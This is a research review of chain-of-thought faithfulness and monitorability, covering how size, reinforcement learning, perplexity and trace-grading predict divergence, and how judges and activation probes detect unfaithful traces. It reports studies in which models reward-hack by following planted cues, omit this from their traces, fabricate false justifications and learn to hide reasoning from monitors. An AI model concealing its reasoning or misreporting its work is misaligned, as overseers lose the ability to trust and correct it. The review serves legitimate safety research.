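| MMLU-Redux | 1.6% | 0.8% | 62.4% | 62.4% |

The flagged figures are shares of traces, except for tool use, where they are the average share of planning blocks flagged per trace. Only the programming result is large enough to stand out. Parekh and Goyal report a 100% reduction for school mathematics, where the number of flagged traces fell from three in 500 to none.

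The probe used in training also produced these figures, so they need an independent check. GPT-4.1, which saw no probe scores, rated 49 of 100 programming traces as faithful without the filter and 73 of 100 with it. Shorter traces alone do not explain the effect. When Parekh and Goyal penalised long responses instead, the programming traces became shorter, but the flagged share rose to 37.4%.

It is unclear whether the filter affects accuracy. On the programming problems, the final model solved 24 of 131 with the filter and 28 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Parekh and Goyal's main table instead gives the best validation score during training, which was higher with the filter (37% versus 30%). They trained only one model per condition, so some of the differences may come from random variation between training runs.

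The model also had no confirmation that its first correct answer was correct, so the labels count a sensible check of that answer as performative. Training against such steps might discourage checking in general, including on problems where the first answer is wrong. The accuracy results are too noisy to show whether this happened.

The labels also make the results hard to compare with other work. Boppana and colleagues found a great deal of performative reasoning on MMLU-Redux in two large models, whereas Parekh and Goyal flagged only 1.6% of traces even without the filter. Their model was much smaller, which fits the size trend, but they also used a different measure and a strict cutoff. On the programming problems, the most performative third of traces had about 33% accuracy and the least performative third about 9%. Part of this correlation comes from the labels, because a trace that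 never reaches a correct answer has no performative steps by definition. This limits how much the correlation supports the idea that models reason more performatively on problems they find easy.

In programming, much of the text that disappeared came from a habit of restarting a finished solution under a heading such as "Approach" or "Explanation". Without the filter, 72% of the highly performative traces did this, and with the filter none did. If training can remove so much of this text while the problems stay the same, a forecast based on task difficulty could be out of date as soon as the developer changes how it rewards the model.

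## Whether size and training predict divergence

Developers know a model's size and training before they read any of its chains of thought, so both would be convenient predictors of divergence. The claim that size predicts divergence dates from 2023, when Lanham and colleagues compared models with 810 million to 175 billion parameters from one proprietary family. To save computation, they replaced their early-answering and added-mistakes tests with a simpler measure, the share of questions on which a model gives the same answer with and without a chain of thought. They took an unchanged answer as a sign that the chain of thought was post-hoc.

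Lanham and colleagues measured how often models gave the same answer with and without writing out their reasoning. On eight sets of multiple-choice questions, this share fell as the models grew to 13 billion parameters, then rose again in larger ones. They concluded that, on any given task, only models in a middle range of ability seem to write faithful reasoning. If they were right, choosing a more capable model would often mean accepting less faithful explanations.

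### Unchanged answers and accuracy

*Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (Bentham, Stringham and Marasović, 2024) repeated the comparison with three families of open models. In Llama 2 (7, 13 and 70 billion parameters), the share of unchanged answers rose with size. In Pythia (70 million to 2.8 billion), it fell and then rose, as in the original family, but the turning point was at 1 billion parameters instead of 13 billion. FLAN-T5 showed no clear trend by itself.

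No Pythia model beat random guessing on every set of questions, and weak models often favor one letter. A model that always picks A never changes its answer, for a reason that has nothing to do with its trace. To correct for this, Bentham and colleagues shuffled the options and measured how often a model picked the same letter as before, both times without a chain of thought. They then divided:

normalised score = (share of answers unchanged by a chain of thought) / (share of letters unchanged by shuffling)

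The table applies this formula to four invented models on questions with four options. A higher score is supposed to mean less faithful.

| Model | Unchanged by a chain of thought | Unchanged by shuffling | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks A | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| Guesses at random | 25% | 25% | 1 |
| Guesses without a trace, always right with one | 25% | 25% | 1 |
| Always right, with or without a trace | 100% | 25% | 4 |

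The first and last models have the same raw share but different normalised scores. Normalising lowered the high values for the weakest Pythia models and made the curve much shallower. Values for Llama 2 still rose with model size.

Bentham and colleagues then compared the scores with accuracy, treating each model on each set of questions as one point. Accuracy explained almost none of the variation in the raw share (R² = 0.025) but most of the variation in the normalised score (R² = 0.74).

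The last row of the table shows why this undermines the original reading. That model gets the worst possible score because it can answer without writing a chain of thought, whatever its traces contain. If a model's accuracy is a without a chain of thought and b with one, it must be right both times on at least a + b − 1 of the questions. With accuracies of 90% and 95%, at least 85% of its answers stay the same. Such a model would look unfaithful even if every trace recorded exactly how it reached the answer.

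The third row shows that high accuracy with a trace doesn't automatically produce a bad score. The correlation presumably arose because the models that did well on these questions with a trace could mostly do well without one. The measure therefore comes close to measuring how necessary the trace is, and Lanham and colleagues' finding is better described as the trace being less necessary for the larger models. That fits Boppana and colleagues' later finding that smaller models reasoned less performatively on easy questions.

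Parameter count is a poor guide even to necessity, because the turning point came at a different size in each model family. Lanham and colleagues thought the turning point also depended on the difficulty of the task. Bentham and colleagues tested this with sums of two-digit and three-digit numbers, and the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model changed its answers most often on both. But they compared only three sizes, so they could easily have missed a shift.

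Size explained very little of the variation in acknowledgement among the models Young tested, so there is even less reason to rely on it to predict omission rates.

### Reasoning models and ordinary models

Training to reason looks like a better predictor. In Chua and Evans (2025), DeepSeek-R1 mentioned the cues that swayed it 59% of the time, while DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary chat model, did so only 7% of the time. The two models share a pretrained base, so a difference in pretraining can't explain why their rates differ.

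Trace length might explain why reasoning models mention the cue more often than ordinary models. Suppose an ordinary model has a 7% chance of mentioning the cue in a short trace, and a reasoning model writes the equivalent of 12 such traces, each with the same independent chance. The reasoning model would mention the cue at least once in 1 − 0.93¹², or 58%, of its traces. Reasoning training could produce nearly the whole gap this way without making any given passage more likely to mention the cue. Readers of the trace would still benefit from the extra mentions, but a developer who shortened the traces would lose them.

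The matched Qwen pair in *Biases in the Blind Spot* showed no such advantage for the reasoning model on natural biases in loan decisions. The results may conflict because longer traces would help a model report a cue planted in the prompt but not a preference acquired in training. A model that goes back over the question several times has several chances to repeat the cue, but the prompt doesn't state the preference. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, provides some indirect support. It found that models with more monitorable traces attended more to the prompt while writing, but this is only a correlation.

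The two comparisons also used different measures. Chua and Evans measured how often a model mentions a cue, while the loan study counted the biases that a model cited in at most 30% of the decisions that flipped. If reasoning training raised the citation rate for a bias from 5% to 25%, the first measure would show a large improvement, but the second would not change.

The models also differ, so the kind of influence, the measure and the model all changed together. Testing both pairs of models on both kinds of influence with the same measure would separate these explanations. Until then, it is reasonable to expect a reasoning model to mention explicit cues more often than its ordinary counterpart, but not to expect the same for biases it acquired in training.

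### What the reward pays for

Comparing two finished models shows only the combined effect of all the differences in their training. Chen and colleagues (2025) instead followed one model through reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers and ignored the reasoning trace. The model acknowledged planted cues increasingly often at first, but the gains then levelled off, so the amount of such training predicts disclosure only early in a run.

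*Monitorability as a Free Gift* also reports gains from this kind of training, though very hard problems produced almost none compared with problems of medium difficulty. Training with a longer context sometimes reduced the gains even when it improved performance. The gains also coincided with lower entropy, meaning that the models' responses became more uniform. More uniform responses are easier for a monitor to predict, so some of the gain may have occurred without the traces describing the causes of an answer more fully.

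In the same study, models were consistently less monitorable on harder tasks, even though a model has to write out more of its work on a hard problem. One possible reason is that monitorability also depends on how well the monitor can follow the model's reasoning, and hard problems are difficult for the monitor too.

In another experiment, Chen and colleagues rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that a cue pointed to. Choosing these answers is a reward hack, a way to collect reward without doing the task properly. In most environments, the models mentioned the hack in fewer than 2% of cases. *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), an article in the Brazilian magazine Exame, adds that the models often made up false arguments for the wrong answers.

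This training acts mainly on the influence rate. Suppose that, before training, a cue changes the answer in 20% of runs and the trace omits it in 75% of those, so that 15% of all runs have a hidden influence. If training raises the influence rate to 95% and the omission rate is 98%, the share becomes 93%. The omission rate has risen by less than a third, while the share of runs with a hidden influence has grown sixfold. (These figures are invented, apart from the 98%, which matches the result for most environments.)

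Neither experiment graded the trace, but disclosure became more common in one and almost never occurred in the other. Knowing only that a developer had used reinforcement learning would not be enough to predict which would happen. Someone would also need to know whether the model could earn the reward by following a cue that requires no reasoning.

Rewards that depend on the reasoning trace are a more obvious danger. *Predicting When RL Training Breaks Chain of Thought* explains that penalizing problematic reasoning can teach a model to hide that reasoning while the behavior continues. But it calls the earlier evidence inconsistent, because the traces stayed legible under this pressure in some experiments.

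OpenAI accidentally tested this when it graded the chain of thought while training some of its models. After discovering the mistake, it investigated and concluded that the grading was unlikely to have substantially affected monitorability. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* largely agrees, and says the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern about deploying these models. Grading the chain of thought is still a good reason to check a model more carefully, but it doesn't reliably predict how much worse the chain of thought will be.

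### A passing phase in small transformers

Divergence may also depend on how far training has progressed. *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues, 2025) studied this in 12-layer transformers trained from scratch on an invented world of 1,000 entities. The models learned simple facts about every entity, such as Alice's height or where she works. They also saw questions that combined several facts, but only for about 90% of the entities. The test questions covered the remaining 10%, so a model had to apply what it had learned about combining facts to new entities.

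For each task, Pengmei and colleagues trained one model to give only the answer and another to write the intermediate steps first. Because they had generated the world, they knew the right steps for every question and could score the model's written steps separately from its answer.

Early in training, the models that wrote traces often gave the right answer after skipping steps or contradicting them, so the share of right answers was higher than the share of right answers with right traces. This gap closed with more training. The table gives results on new entities after up to 200,000 training steps, with partial credit for sorting answers.

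| Task | Right answer, trained on answers only | Right answer, trained with traces | Right trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the largest of three | 91% | 96% | 95% |
| Sort three | 18% | 92% | 99% |
| Follow two links, such as employer and then city | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Find the one entity that meets two conditions | 0% | 1% | 93% |

On the last task, the model nearly always wrote the right steps and then gave the wrong answer. The trace may correctly record the lookups while the model fails to combine them, so this need not be a divergence. It does show that, even after long training, a model can learn to write a good trace without learning to use it.

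A right answer after a wrong trace is reasonable evidence that something other than the written steps produced the answer. But the scoring required the steps in a set order, so it would also have marked a trace wrong for giving valid steps in a different order. The small transformers learned by imitating correct traces for one task, whereas a large language model learns from human text and then often from rewards. Pengmei and colleagues suggest that longer training could bring traces into line with answers. The plateau that Chen and colleagues reported is a reason to doubt that this would be enough for a large reasoning model.

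### Better prediction and less need to write

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) examined pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and model-generated data. Its two proxies for monitorability were how well a model solves problems without a chain of thought and how far it can reshape its own chain of thought, called controllability. Lower perplexity in the base model and some architecture changes improved reasoning without a chain of thought, while reinforcement learning and model-generated data could increase controllability.

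Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Researchers usually report its logarithm:

log-perplexity = −average of ln p(next token | earlier text)

*OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* (Free Press Journal) reports that OpenAI gave figures of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a later model that began to solve open mathematics problems. If these are average losses per token, measured in nats, the typical probability the models gave the correct next token rose from 37% to 40% and then 47%.

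This makes perplexity attractive as a predictor. Developers can measure it before training a model to reason, and it should indicate how much the finished model can do without writing out its reasoning. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi observes that OpenAI's perplexity figures changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and then improved sharply. If perplexity were the main cause, the ability to reason without writing should also have changed little for years and then jumped. Training after pretraining could obscure this pattern, since it also changes what a model can do in a single step.

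GPT-6 Astra's traces are harder to monitor than those of OpenAI's earlier models, as this account would predict, but several possible causes changed at once, and an outsider can't separate them by comparing the models. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* reports that Tomek Korbak, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, attributed the decline to greater intelligence, not to architectural changes. Korbak is also an author of the November study, which found that some architectural changes improve a model's ability to reason without writing a trace. Both claims can be true if the architectural changes in Astra had little effect. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* raises another possibility, that newer pretraining data may contain many examples of AI companies monitoring chains of thought.

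The November study calls both measures imperfect proxies. Like necessity, a model's ability to reason without a written trace limits how much it could hide but does not reliably predict how much it does hide.

Controllability has a similar weakness. The business magazine Inc. Russia reported that in some of the study's tests, models with more control over their traces were no better at evading monitors. The effect of training on controllability is also unsettled, because OpenAI reported in March 2026 that controllability fell with more post-training.

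The researchers nevertheless expect models to become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) draws on the institute's own tests of models before release and reports that several of the properties that make systems monitorable are weakening.

Guan and colleagues found that longer reasoning traces are typically easier to monitor. A smaller model that writes a long trace can sometimes match the performance of a larger one that writes a short trace, so developers can choose the model that is easier to monitor, although it needs more computation to produce each answer. A forecast based on model size alone would miss the effect of this choice.

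### Training for informative traces

Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, tried to improve traces directly. They added a stage of training that rewards a trace for being informative about the model's own output, measured by mutual information. For a trace C and an output A, the standard definition is

I(C; A) = H(A) − H(A | C)

H(A) is the uncertainty about the output before reading the trace, and H(A | C) is the uncertainty that remains after reading it. With four equally likely answers, H(A) is 2 bits. A trace that narrows them to two equally likely answers provides 1 bit of information, and a trace that leaves only one possible answer provides 2 bits.

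The method needs no labelled examples and no monitor. Avoiding a monitor matters because a model trained against a particular monitor may learn to pass that monitor's checks while behaving as before.

Bakker and Anwar tested the method on three models whose traces they or others had deliberately made less monitorable. One had learned to compress its traces, another had learned to hide things from a monitor, and the third had been trained further on synthetic documents. The method improved monitorability in all three. In models whose traces nobody had degraded, it made unsafe responses easier for monitors and probes to predict, and it made traces more relevant to the final answer and more consistent with outputs.

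These comparisons use the same model before and after one change, so they are better evidence about training than most comparisons between released models. They show that a model's size or ability alone does not determine the link between its trace and its output.

However, the objective doesn't directly reward a model for disclosing what caused its answer. As with the information-flow measures of Jia and colleagues, a trace could score perfectly by making the answer clear and still omit the cue behind it. The method should therefore help most when a monitor needs to know what a model is about to do. The cue tests of Chen and colleagues could show whether it lowers omission rates.

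### Comparisons within and between model lines

Within one model line, the training feature that best predicts divergence is probably which answers are rewarded. Rewarding answers that follow a cue makes hidden influence more common, and rewarding correct answers improves disclosure for a while. Lower perplexity predicts that a model can do more without writing out its reasoning, but it is much more loosely related to what the model omits. "More post-training" is too vague to be a useful predictor, since OLMo 3's omission rate rose between two successive stages of its training, whereas disclosure improved early in Chen and colleagues' training.

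Comparisons between model families are much harder to interpret. Developers choose different data, rewards and trace lengths, and they often change all of them between releases. *Open Weight Training Practices and Implications for CoT* reviews what developers of open-weight models have disclosed about training practices that could affect the chain of thought. These disclosures can suggest why two models differ, but they can't isolate a cause when the models' training differs in many ways.

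Even DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, which share a base model, differ in both their training rewards and the length of their reasoning traces. A cleaner comparison would use checkpoints from a single training run and keep the cues, the judge and the trace length fixed.

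## Whether single unfaithful traces can be recognised

A model's size and training might help someone estimate how often its traces mislead, but a user usually has to decide whether to trust a single trace. To test detectors of unfaithful traces, researchers need traces already known to be faithful or unfaithful. They have obtained these by asking people to label ordinary traces and by inducing models to write unfaithful ones.

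### Labels from human readers

Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had two specialists label more than 1,000 traces for *FaithCoT-Bench*. The traces came from four models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash) answering 378 questions on logic, algebra, biomedicine and common misconceptions. The specialists first worked alone, then discussed the cases where they disagreed or felt unsure, and discarded those they could not settle. Their final agreement was high, with a kappa between 0.81 and 0.97 depending on the subject, but it was measured after these discussions, so it doesn't show that two people would reach the same labels independently.

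Unfaithful traces were more frequent in biomedicine and common misconceptions, the subjects that depend most on knowledge. Shen and colleagues suggest that models invent plausible explanations when they lack the facts. In logic, 18% of traces were unfaithful on easy questions and 38% on hard ones. This seems to contradict Barez and colleagues' suggestion that traces may be more faithful on challenging tasks.

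Both patterns depend on what the annotators counted as unfaithful. They were instructed to read the question, the trace and the final answer, so they could not see the computation. They classified about 42% of the unfaithful traces as post-hoc rationalisations and 57.7% as "spurious reasoning chains", with gaps, contradictions or irrelevant steps. The most common single fault was a skipped step, in 24% of unfaithful traces.

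A trace with a gap in its reasoning can still be accurate. If a model recalls a fact and chooses an option with little reasoning in between, a trace that goes straight from the fact to the option describes what happened. Recall often has no intermediate steps to write down, which could explain part of the higher rate in the knowledge-heavy subjects. Hard questions also produce more muddled reasoning, whether or not the trace describes it accurately.

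One published example asks what "coma" originally stood for. The model wrote that the word comes from the Greek for deep sleep, concluded that it was never an abbreviation, and chose the correct option. The annotators labelled this trace unfaithful because the model overturned earlier reasoning without explanation, but it is hard to see what it overturned.

The labels probably also miss many well-written rationalisations, such as GPT-3.5's biased argument about oil spills. A detector can therefore agree with the labels without any information about the model's computation.

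Shen and colleagues tested 11 detectors against the labels, and a judge did best in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and subject. They scored the detectors by F1, which combines precision P (the share of flagged traces that are unfaithful) and recall R (the share of unfaithful traces that the detector flags):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The paper concludes that stronger models write unfaithful traces that are harder to detect, because F1 scores were often lower for GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. But F1 also falls when unfaithful traces are rarer. On the algebra questions, random guessing scored only 10 and 14 (out of 100) for these two models, compared with 37 and 41 for the two open-weight ones. The questions about misconceptions are better evidence, because guessing scored 35 for both Qwen2.5 and Gemini, while the judge scored 76 for Qwen2.5 and 51 for Gemini.

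### Right answers and wrong answers

Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, used the same labels to study what detectors pick up. They found that much of the detectors' apparent success comes from the benchmark's traces with wrong answers being labelled unfaithful more often. The table gives the counts for the 1,303 traces with a complete label.

| | Labelled faithful | Labelled unfaithful |
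|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 682 | 107 |
| Wrong answer | 281 | 233 |

Of the 340 unfaithful traces, 233 (69%) end in a wrong answer, compared with 281 of the 963 faithful ones (29%). Suppose a detector knows only whether the answer is wrong. Its AUROC is

½ × (1 + share of unfaithful traces with wrong answers − share of faithful traces with wrong answers)

which is ½ × (1 + 0.69 − 0.29), or 0.70. Angdembay and colleagues report 0.696 for the 633 traces on which they could compute all their other scores. A user couldn't apply this detector without knowing the right answer, but it is a useful baseline.

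The baseline depends on the version of the data. In the original benchmark paper, 204 of 389 unfaithful traces (52%) ended in wrong answers, and the same formula gives an AUROC of 0.64. The number of unfaithful traces with right answers fell from 185 in the paper to 107 in the later release, although the total number of traces grew. Until July 2026, the release notes also had the codes for right and wrong answers reversed. Angdembay and colleagues found this error by checking the codes against the stored answers, so it does not affect their results. The changing counts are still a reason to treat the labels as noisy.

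They compared wrongness with several scores computed from a trace or from the model's answer probabilities. They also used GPT-4o-mini as a judge to rate the unfaithfulness of each trace from 0 to 100. They gave it the question, the options and the whole response, but not the correct answer. Each AUROC below is for the direction the score's designers intended, so a value under 0.5 means that the score tends to rate unfaithful traces as more faithful than faithful ones.

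| Detector | All traces | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 0.782 | 0.830 | 0.679 |
| Wrongness of the answer | 0.696 | – | – |
| Number of steps | 0.575 | 0.622 | 0.547 |
| Number of unsupported steps | 0.569 | 0.626 | 0.541 |
| Movement of the answer between steps | 0.374 | 0.341 | 0.519 |
| Effect of removing steps | 0.349 | 0.333 | 0.470 |

The judge's figures cover all 1,303 traces, while the others cover only the 633 from the two open-weight models. On those 633, it scored 0.771, so the difference in samples hardly matters. The judge was the only detector that scored higher than wrongness.

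On wrong answers, none of the computed scores did detectably better than chance, but the confidence intervals are wide, so the scores could still contain a weak signal. On right answers, the scores did somewhat better, but not well enough to identify individual unfaithful traces. Among the open-weight models' traces with right answers, 20% were unfaithful. If someone reversed the step-removal score and flagged the traces it then ranked as most suspicious, on average about 37% of them would be unfaithful.

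The judge also scored lower on wrong answers than on right ones. The gap was small in algebra (0.880 against 0.905) and larger in the other three subjects, where it scored between 0.60 and 0.64 on wrong answers and between 0.71 and 0.80 on right ones. Algebra may be easier because a reader can check whether each line follows from the one before.

Even the AUROC of 0.679 overstates how well the judge detects single unfaithful traces. Within each of the four models, its AUROC on wrong answers was between 0.60 and 0.66. Pooling raises the figure because a judge that rates traces from one model or subject as less faithful overall scores higher if that model or subject has more unfaithful traces. These differences don't help a user who is checking one model's answers in one subject.

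The judge's instructions also defined unfaithfulness much as the annotators' did, including steps that do not support the answer. Its score of 0.830 on right answers is therefore good evidence that a language model can recognise what human readers find suspicious, but much weaker evidence that the judge could catch an argument that reads well while concealing a cue.

### Why the step-removal score points the wrong way

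The step-removal score is supposed to be high when a trace is faithful. It takes the probability of the model's answer given the full trace and compares it with the probability after deleting one step, then averages over all the steps:

score = average of |p(answer, full trace) − p(answer, trace without step i)|

Faithful traces with right answers had the lowest average score, 0.230. The average was 0.371 for faithful traces with wrong answers, 0.397 for unfaithful traces with wrong answers and 0.405 for unfaithful traces with right answers.

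Angdembay and colleagues explain this by the model's ability to recover. A model that has really solved a problem can work out the answer again when a step is missing, so the answer's probability hardly changes and the trace is scored as unfaithful. A rationalised answer depends more on the written argument. If the model could not have reached that answer by itself, it cannot recover it when part of the argument is removed.

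The first half of this explanation is convincing, and deleting "144 = 12 × 12" from a trace about a square root raises the same problem. The second half is less certain. If something else had firmly fixed the answer before the model wrote its rationalisation, deleting a step should make little difference, which was the original reason for the test. The explanation works better if the model started with a weak guess and the written argument then raised its confidence.

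The averages also fit a simpler explanation, that the score mostly separates questions that are easy for the model from harder ones. Only the faithful traces with right answers score clearly lower than the rest. The faithful traces with wrong answers score almost as high as the two unfaithful groups, although nobody thinks they are rationalisations.

Angdembay and colleagues found the same reversal in traces they had produced with cues, where the score's AUROC was 0.389 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.251 for Qwen2.5 7B. But the faithful traces came from questions the model had solved without help, and the unfaithful ones from questions it had first got wrong. Differences in difficulty alone could produce this result, and the researchers acknowledge that it mainly confirms how the score works. The score is not a substitute for known labels, but its reversal doesn't show that the human labels are right.

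### A measure with no consistent link to correctness

Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, found that wrong answers were not consistently less faithful than right ones. They measured faithfulness by whether a model relies on the steps that its trace presents as support for its answer. They tested five open-weight models on two sets of mathematics problems and one set of questions that require combining several facts.

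A strong language model first reads each trace and identifies the smallest set of earlier steps from which the answer follows. Call these steps S, the other steps R, the question q and the answer Y. The measure at the answer is the share of the information the model takes from its earlier steps that comes from outside the supporting set:

unfaithfulness = I(Y; R | q, S) / [I(Y; R | q, S) + I(Y; S | q)]

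The first term is the information the other steps add once the question and the supporting steps are known. The second is the information the supporting steps add to the question. If the supporting steps provide 1.9 bits and the others 0.1, the answer's unfaithfulness is 5%. Liu and colleagues calculate a version of this measure for individual traces from the model's token probabilities.

The researchers checked that the measure responds to hidden influence by giving each model its own earlier answer, saying that an expert considered it correct, and telling the model not to mention this. For Qwen3-30B, the answer's unfaithfulness rose from 3.1% to 5.0% on one set of mathematics problems, from 2.9% to 6.2% on the other, and from 5.5% to 7.7% on the multi-fact questions. The measure moves in the right direction on average, but the changes are small for identifying a single unfaithful trace.

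Across all the models and question sets, the measure rose with the model's uncertainty about its answer, with rank correlations from 0.33 to 0.80. Part of this link may be mechanical. If the supporting steps have already made an answer nearly certain, the other steps can't change it much, so the numerator has to be small.

The link with correctness was inconsistent. Liu and colleagues compare right and wrong answers using Cliff's δ, which converts to an AUROC as (1 + δ)/2. As a detector of wrong answers from Qwen3-30B, their measure would have an AUROC of 0.44 on both sets of mathematics problems and 0.63 on the multi-fact questions. Wrong answers were therefore slightly more faithful than right ones on the mathematics problems, but less faithful on the multi-fact questions. A version of the measure that covers the whole trace reversed these differences.

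Differing definitions of faithfulness can explain much of the apparent conflict with *FaithCoT-Bench*. A wrong answer may depend entirely on an invalid step in the trace. The annotators could call this a broken chain and label the trace unfaithful, whereas the measure from Liu and colleagues can treat it as faithful if the model used the step as the text implies. More than half of the benchmark's unfaithful traces are broken chains, and broken reasoning is more likely to end in a wrong answer. Barez and colleagues distinguish soundness from the other conditions of faithfulness, but the human labels mix them.

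The annotators may also have known which answers were wrong. Their instructions were to ignore correctness, but the published examples include the correct answer, and Angdembay and colleagues consider it plausible that the annotators could see it. They respond that their results stay the same when they use a separate yes-or-no label for faithfulness. That label is a weak check because it comes from the same annotation effort and matches the detailed label in 95.7% of cases.

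Different definitions may not be the whole explanation. The two studies used different question sets and had only one model in common, Llama 3.1 8B, so the tasks could matter too. For now, we can reasonably say that wrong answers in *FaithCoT-Bench* more often come with reasoning that looks bad, but not that a wrong answer makes a trace less likely to reflect the model's computation.

### Activations before and after the trace

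A model's activations might show that a trace is unfaithful even when the text does not. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) gave multiple-choice questions to Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B. They asked each question once without a cue and then with a cue pointing to each option in turn. The cue was an expert's opinion, an answer placed in the model's own earlier reply, or an XML tag.

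They used a keyword search to exclude traces that mentioned the cue. If the model chose the cued option, either the cue had made it switch, which they call motivated reasoning, or it would have chosen that option anyway. They trained a nonlinear probe to distinguish these cases and compared it with a judge, GPT-5-nano, that saw the cue, the trace and the answer.

A probe on the activations at the end of the trace outperformed the judge for all three models, though by a smaller margin for Llama. A probe on the activations just before the trace did about as well as the judge with the whole text. Before the trace, researchers also need to distinguish switches from cases where the model will reject the cue. On this harder task, the probes had AUROCs between 0.65 and 0.82.

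The probes learned from thousands of labelled examples, whereas the judge was a small model with only a prompt. A stronger or better-trained judge might narrow the gap. More importantly, the probes may have detected something other than rationalisation.

Suppose a model answers 75% of four-option questions correctly without a cue and always follows a cue. When the cue points to the model's own answer, the final answer is right 75% of the time. When the cue points elsewhere, the final answer is right only if the model's own answer was wrong and the cue happens to be right, which is 25% × 1/3, or about 8% of the time. Someone who knew only whether each final answer was right could separate the two groups with an AUROC of 0.83.

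Real models sometimes reject cues, so the true overlap could be larger or smaller. But a probe could do well on this task by measuring how well the cued option fits the question, without detecting a rationalisation. Mirtaheri and Belkin leave open which features their probes rely on and whether those features help cause the motivated reasoning.

In the same study, probes at the end of the trace could identify the cued option more than 86% of the time in Qwen and Gemma, although the text never mentioned the cue. They could often do this even when the model had rejected the cue, so information that can be read from the activations does not necessarily determine the answer.

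Probe accuracy also varied over the course of the trace. In one layer of Qwen, on MMLU with the expert cue, a probe identified the cued option 99% of the time at the start of the trace, about as often as chance in the middle, and 95% of the time near the end. A detector applied only to the middle of the trace could have missed the information about the cue.

### Forecasts that change while the text does not

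Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) studied a more natural task in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*. Their main model, Eternis-Forecaster 8B, reads news articles, reasons in writing, and then states the probability of an event. They removed one article at a time and checked whether the probability and the trace changed.

Removing an article moved the stated probability by more than 5 percentage points in 460 of 1,303 cases. In 107 of those (23%), the trace changed no more than it normally does when the model answers the same prompt again. In these hidden cases, the article seems to have influenced the forecast, but removing it had no detectable effect on the trace.

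Some of them may not involve any influence. The researchers averaged each probability over three runs, so a shift of just over 5 points could be sampling variation. They also measured changes in the trace by word and character overlap, which could miss a short but decisive change in the argument.

They then used a probe trained to predict whether a forecast would turn out to be correct. Across all their experiments, the size of the probe's shift had a rank correlation of 0.565 with the size of the shift in the stated probability. In the 107 hidden cases, the probe moved in the same direction as the stated probability 78.5% of the time. The probe shifted by 0.065 on average in these cases, compared with 0.088 in cases where the stated probability changed by a similar amount and the trace changed too.

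Sarfati and colleagues call the probe a lie detector, which seems too strong. The probe measures something like the model's confidence, and the stated probability is the model's report of it, so we would expect the two to change together. Their agreement doesn't identify the article that caused the change or show that the trace concealed it. The method also needs a second run without the article, so it cannot recognise an unfaithful trace from the trace alone.

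The contrast with the text is also less clear than it looks, because the two correlations come from different sets of experiments. The correlation of 0.215 between changes in the trace and changes in the stated probability comes only from the experiments that removed articles. The probe's correlation of 0.565 also includes 489 cases in which a false article was added.

In those cases, the model disclosed the influence of the evidence much more often. It adopted the false evidence and cited it on 81.2% of the questions, and adopted it without mentioning it in any of three traces on only 2.5% (12 questions). A trace can easily mention an article that is in the prompt, but it is much harder to see how it could disclose the effect of one that has been removed. A change in wording is therefore a poor substitute for disclosure in the removal experiments.

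### Features that affect the answer

To show that a model uses some piece of information, researchers have to change that information and observe the effect. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this in five open-weight models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, using sparse autoencoders. These are networks that rewrite a model's activations as features like those Lindsey and colleagues used in circuit tracing.

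Each model answered a question twice, first directly and then after writing a chain of thought, and the researchers kept the cases where the two answers agreed. They recorded which features were active as the model gave each answer, then removed the features active in both from the direct run and measured how far the answer's probability fell. They interpret a large fall as evidence of faithfulness, because it suggests that the chain of thought draws on the same concepts that support the direct answer.

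Feature overlap was a poor predictor of how much the features mattered. Among cases with above-median overlap, 54% also had an above-median fall in probability, compared with the 50% we would expect if the two were unrelated. Two runs can therefore share many readable concepts even when those concepts have little effect on the answer.

Removing the shared features lowered the probability. Removing the same number of randomly chosen features that were active in only one run left it nearly unchanged. Removing the most active features lowered it only slightly more than removing the shared ones.

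This establishes that the model uses the shared features, but it is weaker evidence that those features are linked to faithfulness. Both runs are about to produce the same answer, so some of the shared features may represent that answer. Removing a feature for "the answer is B" would make B less likely even if the chain of thought were a complete rationalisation. The test also doesn't compare the features with what the trace says. In a case study, Wang and colleagues found that the written reasoning did not always mention the shared concepts that mattered.

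### Whether detectors transfer

Angdembay and colleagues also trained probes on the human-labelled traces, separately for right and wrong answers so that the probes could not infer the label from correctness. For Llama's wrong answers, where none of the computed scores worked, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.67 on held-out traces. For Qwen's wrong answers, it reached 0.55, which could be chance. For right answers, Qwen's probe did detectably better than chance (0.70), while Llama had only 26 unfaithful traces, too few for a clear result.

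The probe and the judge seem to detect different things. On Llama's 144 traces with wrong answers, the rank correlation between their scores was only 0.05. Averaging the two scores raised the AUROC to 0.699, from 0.656 for the probe alone and 0.599 for the judge alone.

The evidence that Llama uses what its probe detects is slight. In a test on 51 answers, pushing Llama's activations toward the "unfaithful" side at the strongest setting changed 22% of the answers, compared with 8% for a push in a random direction. Pushing toward the "faithful" side changed no more answers than a random push.

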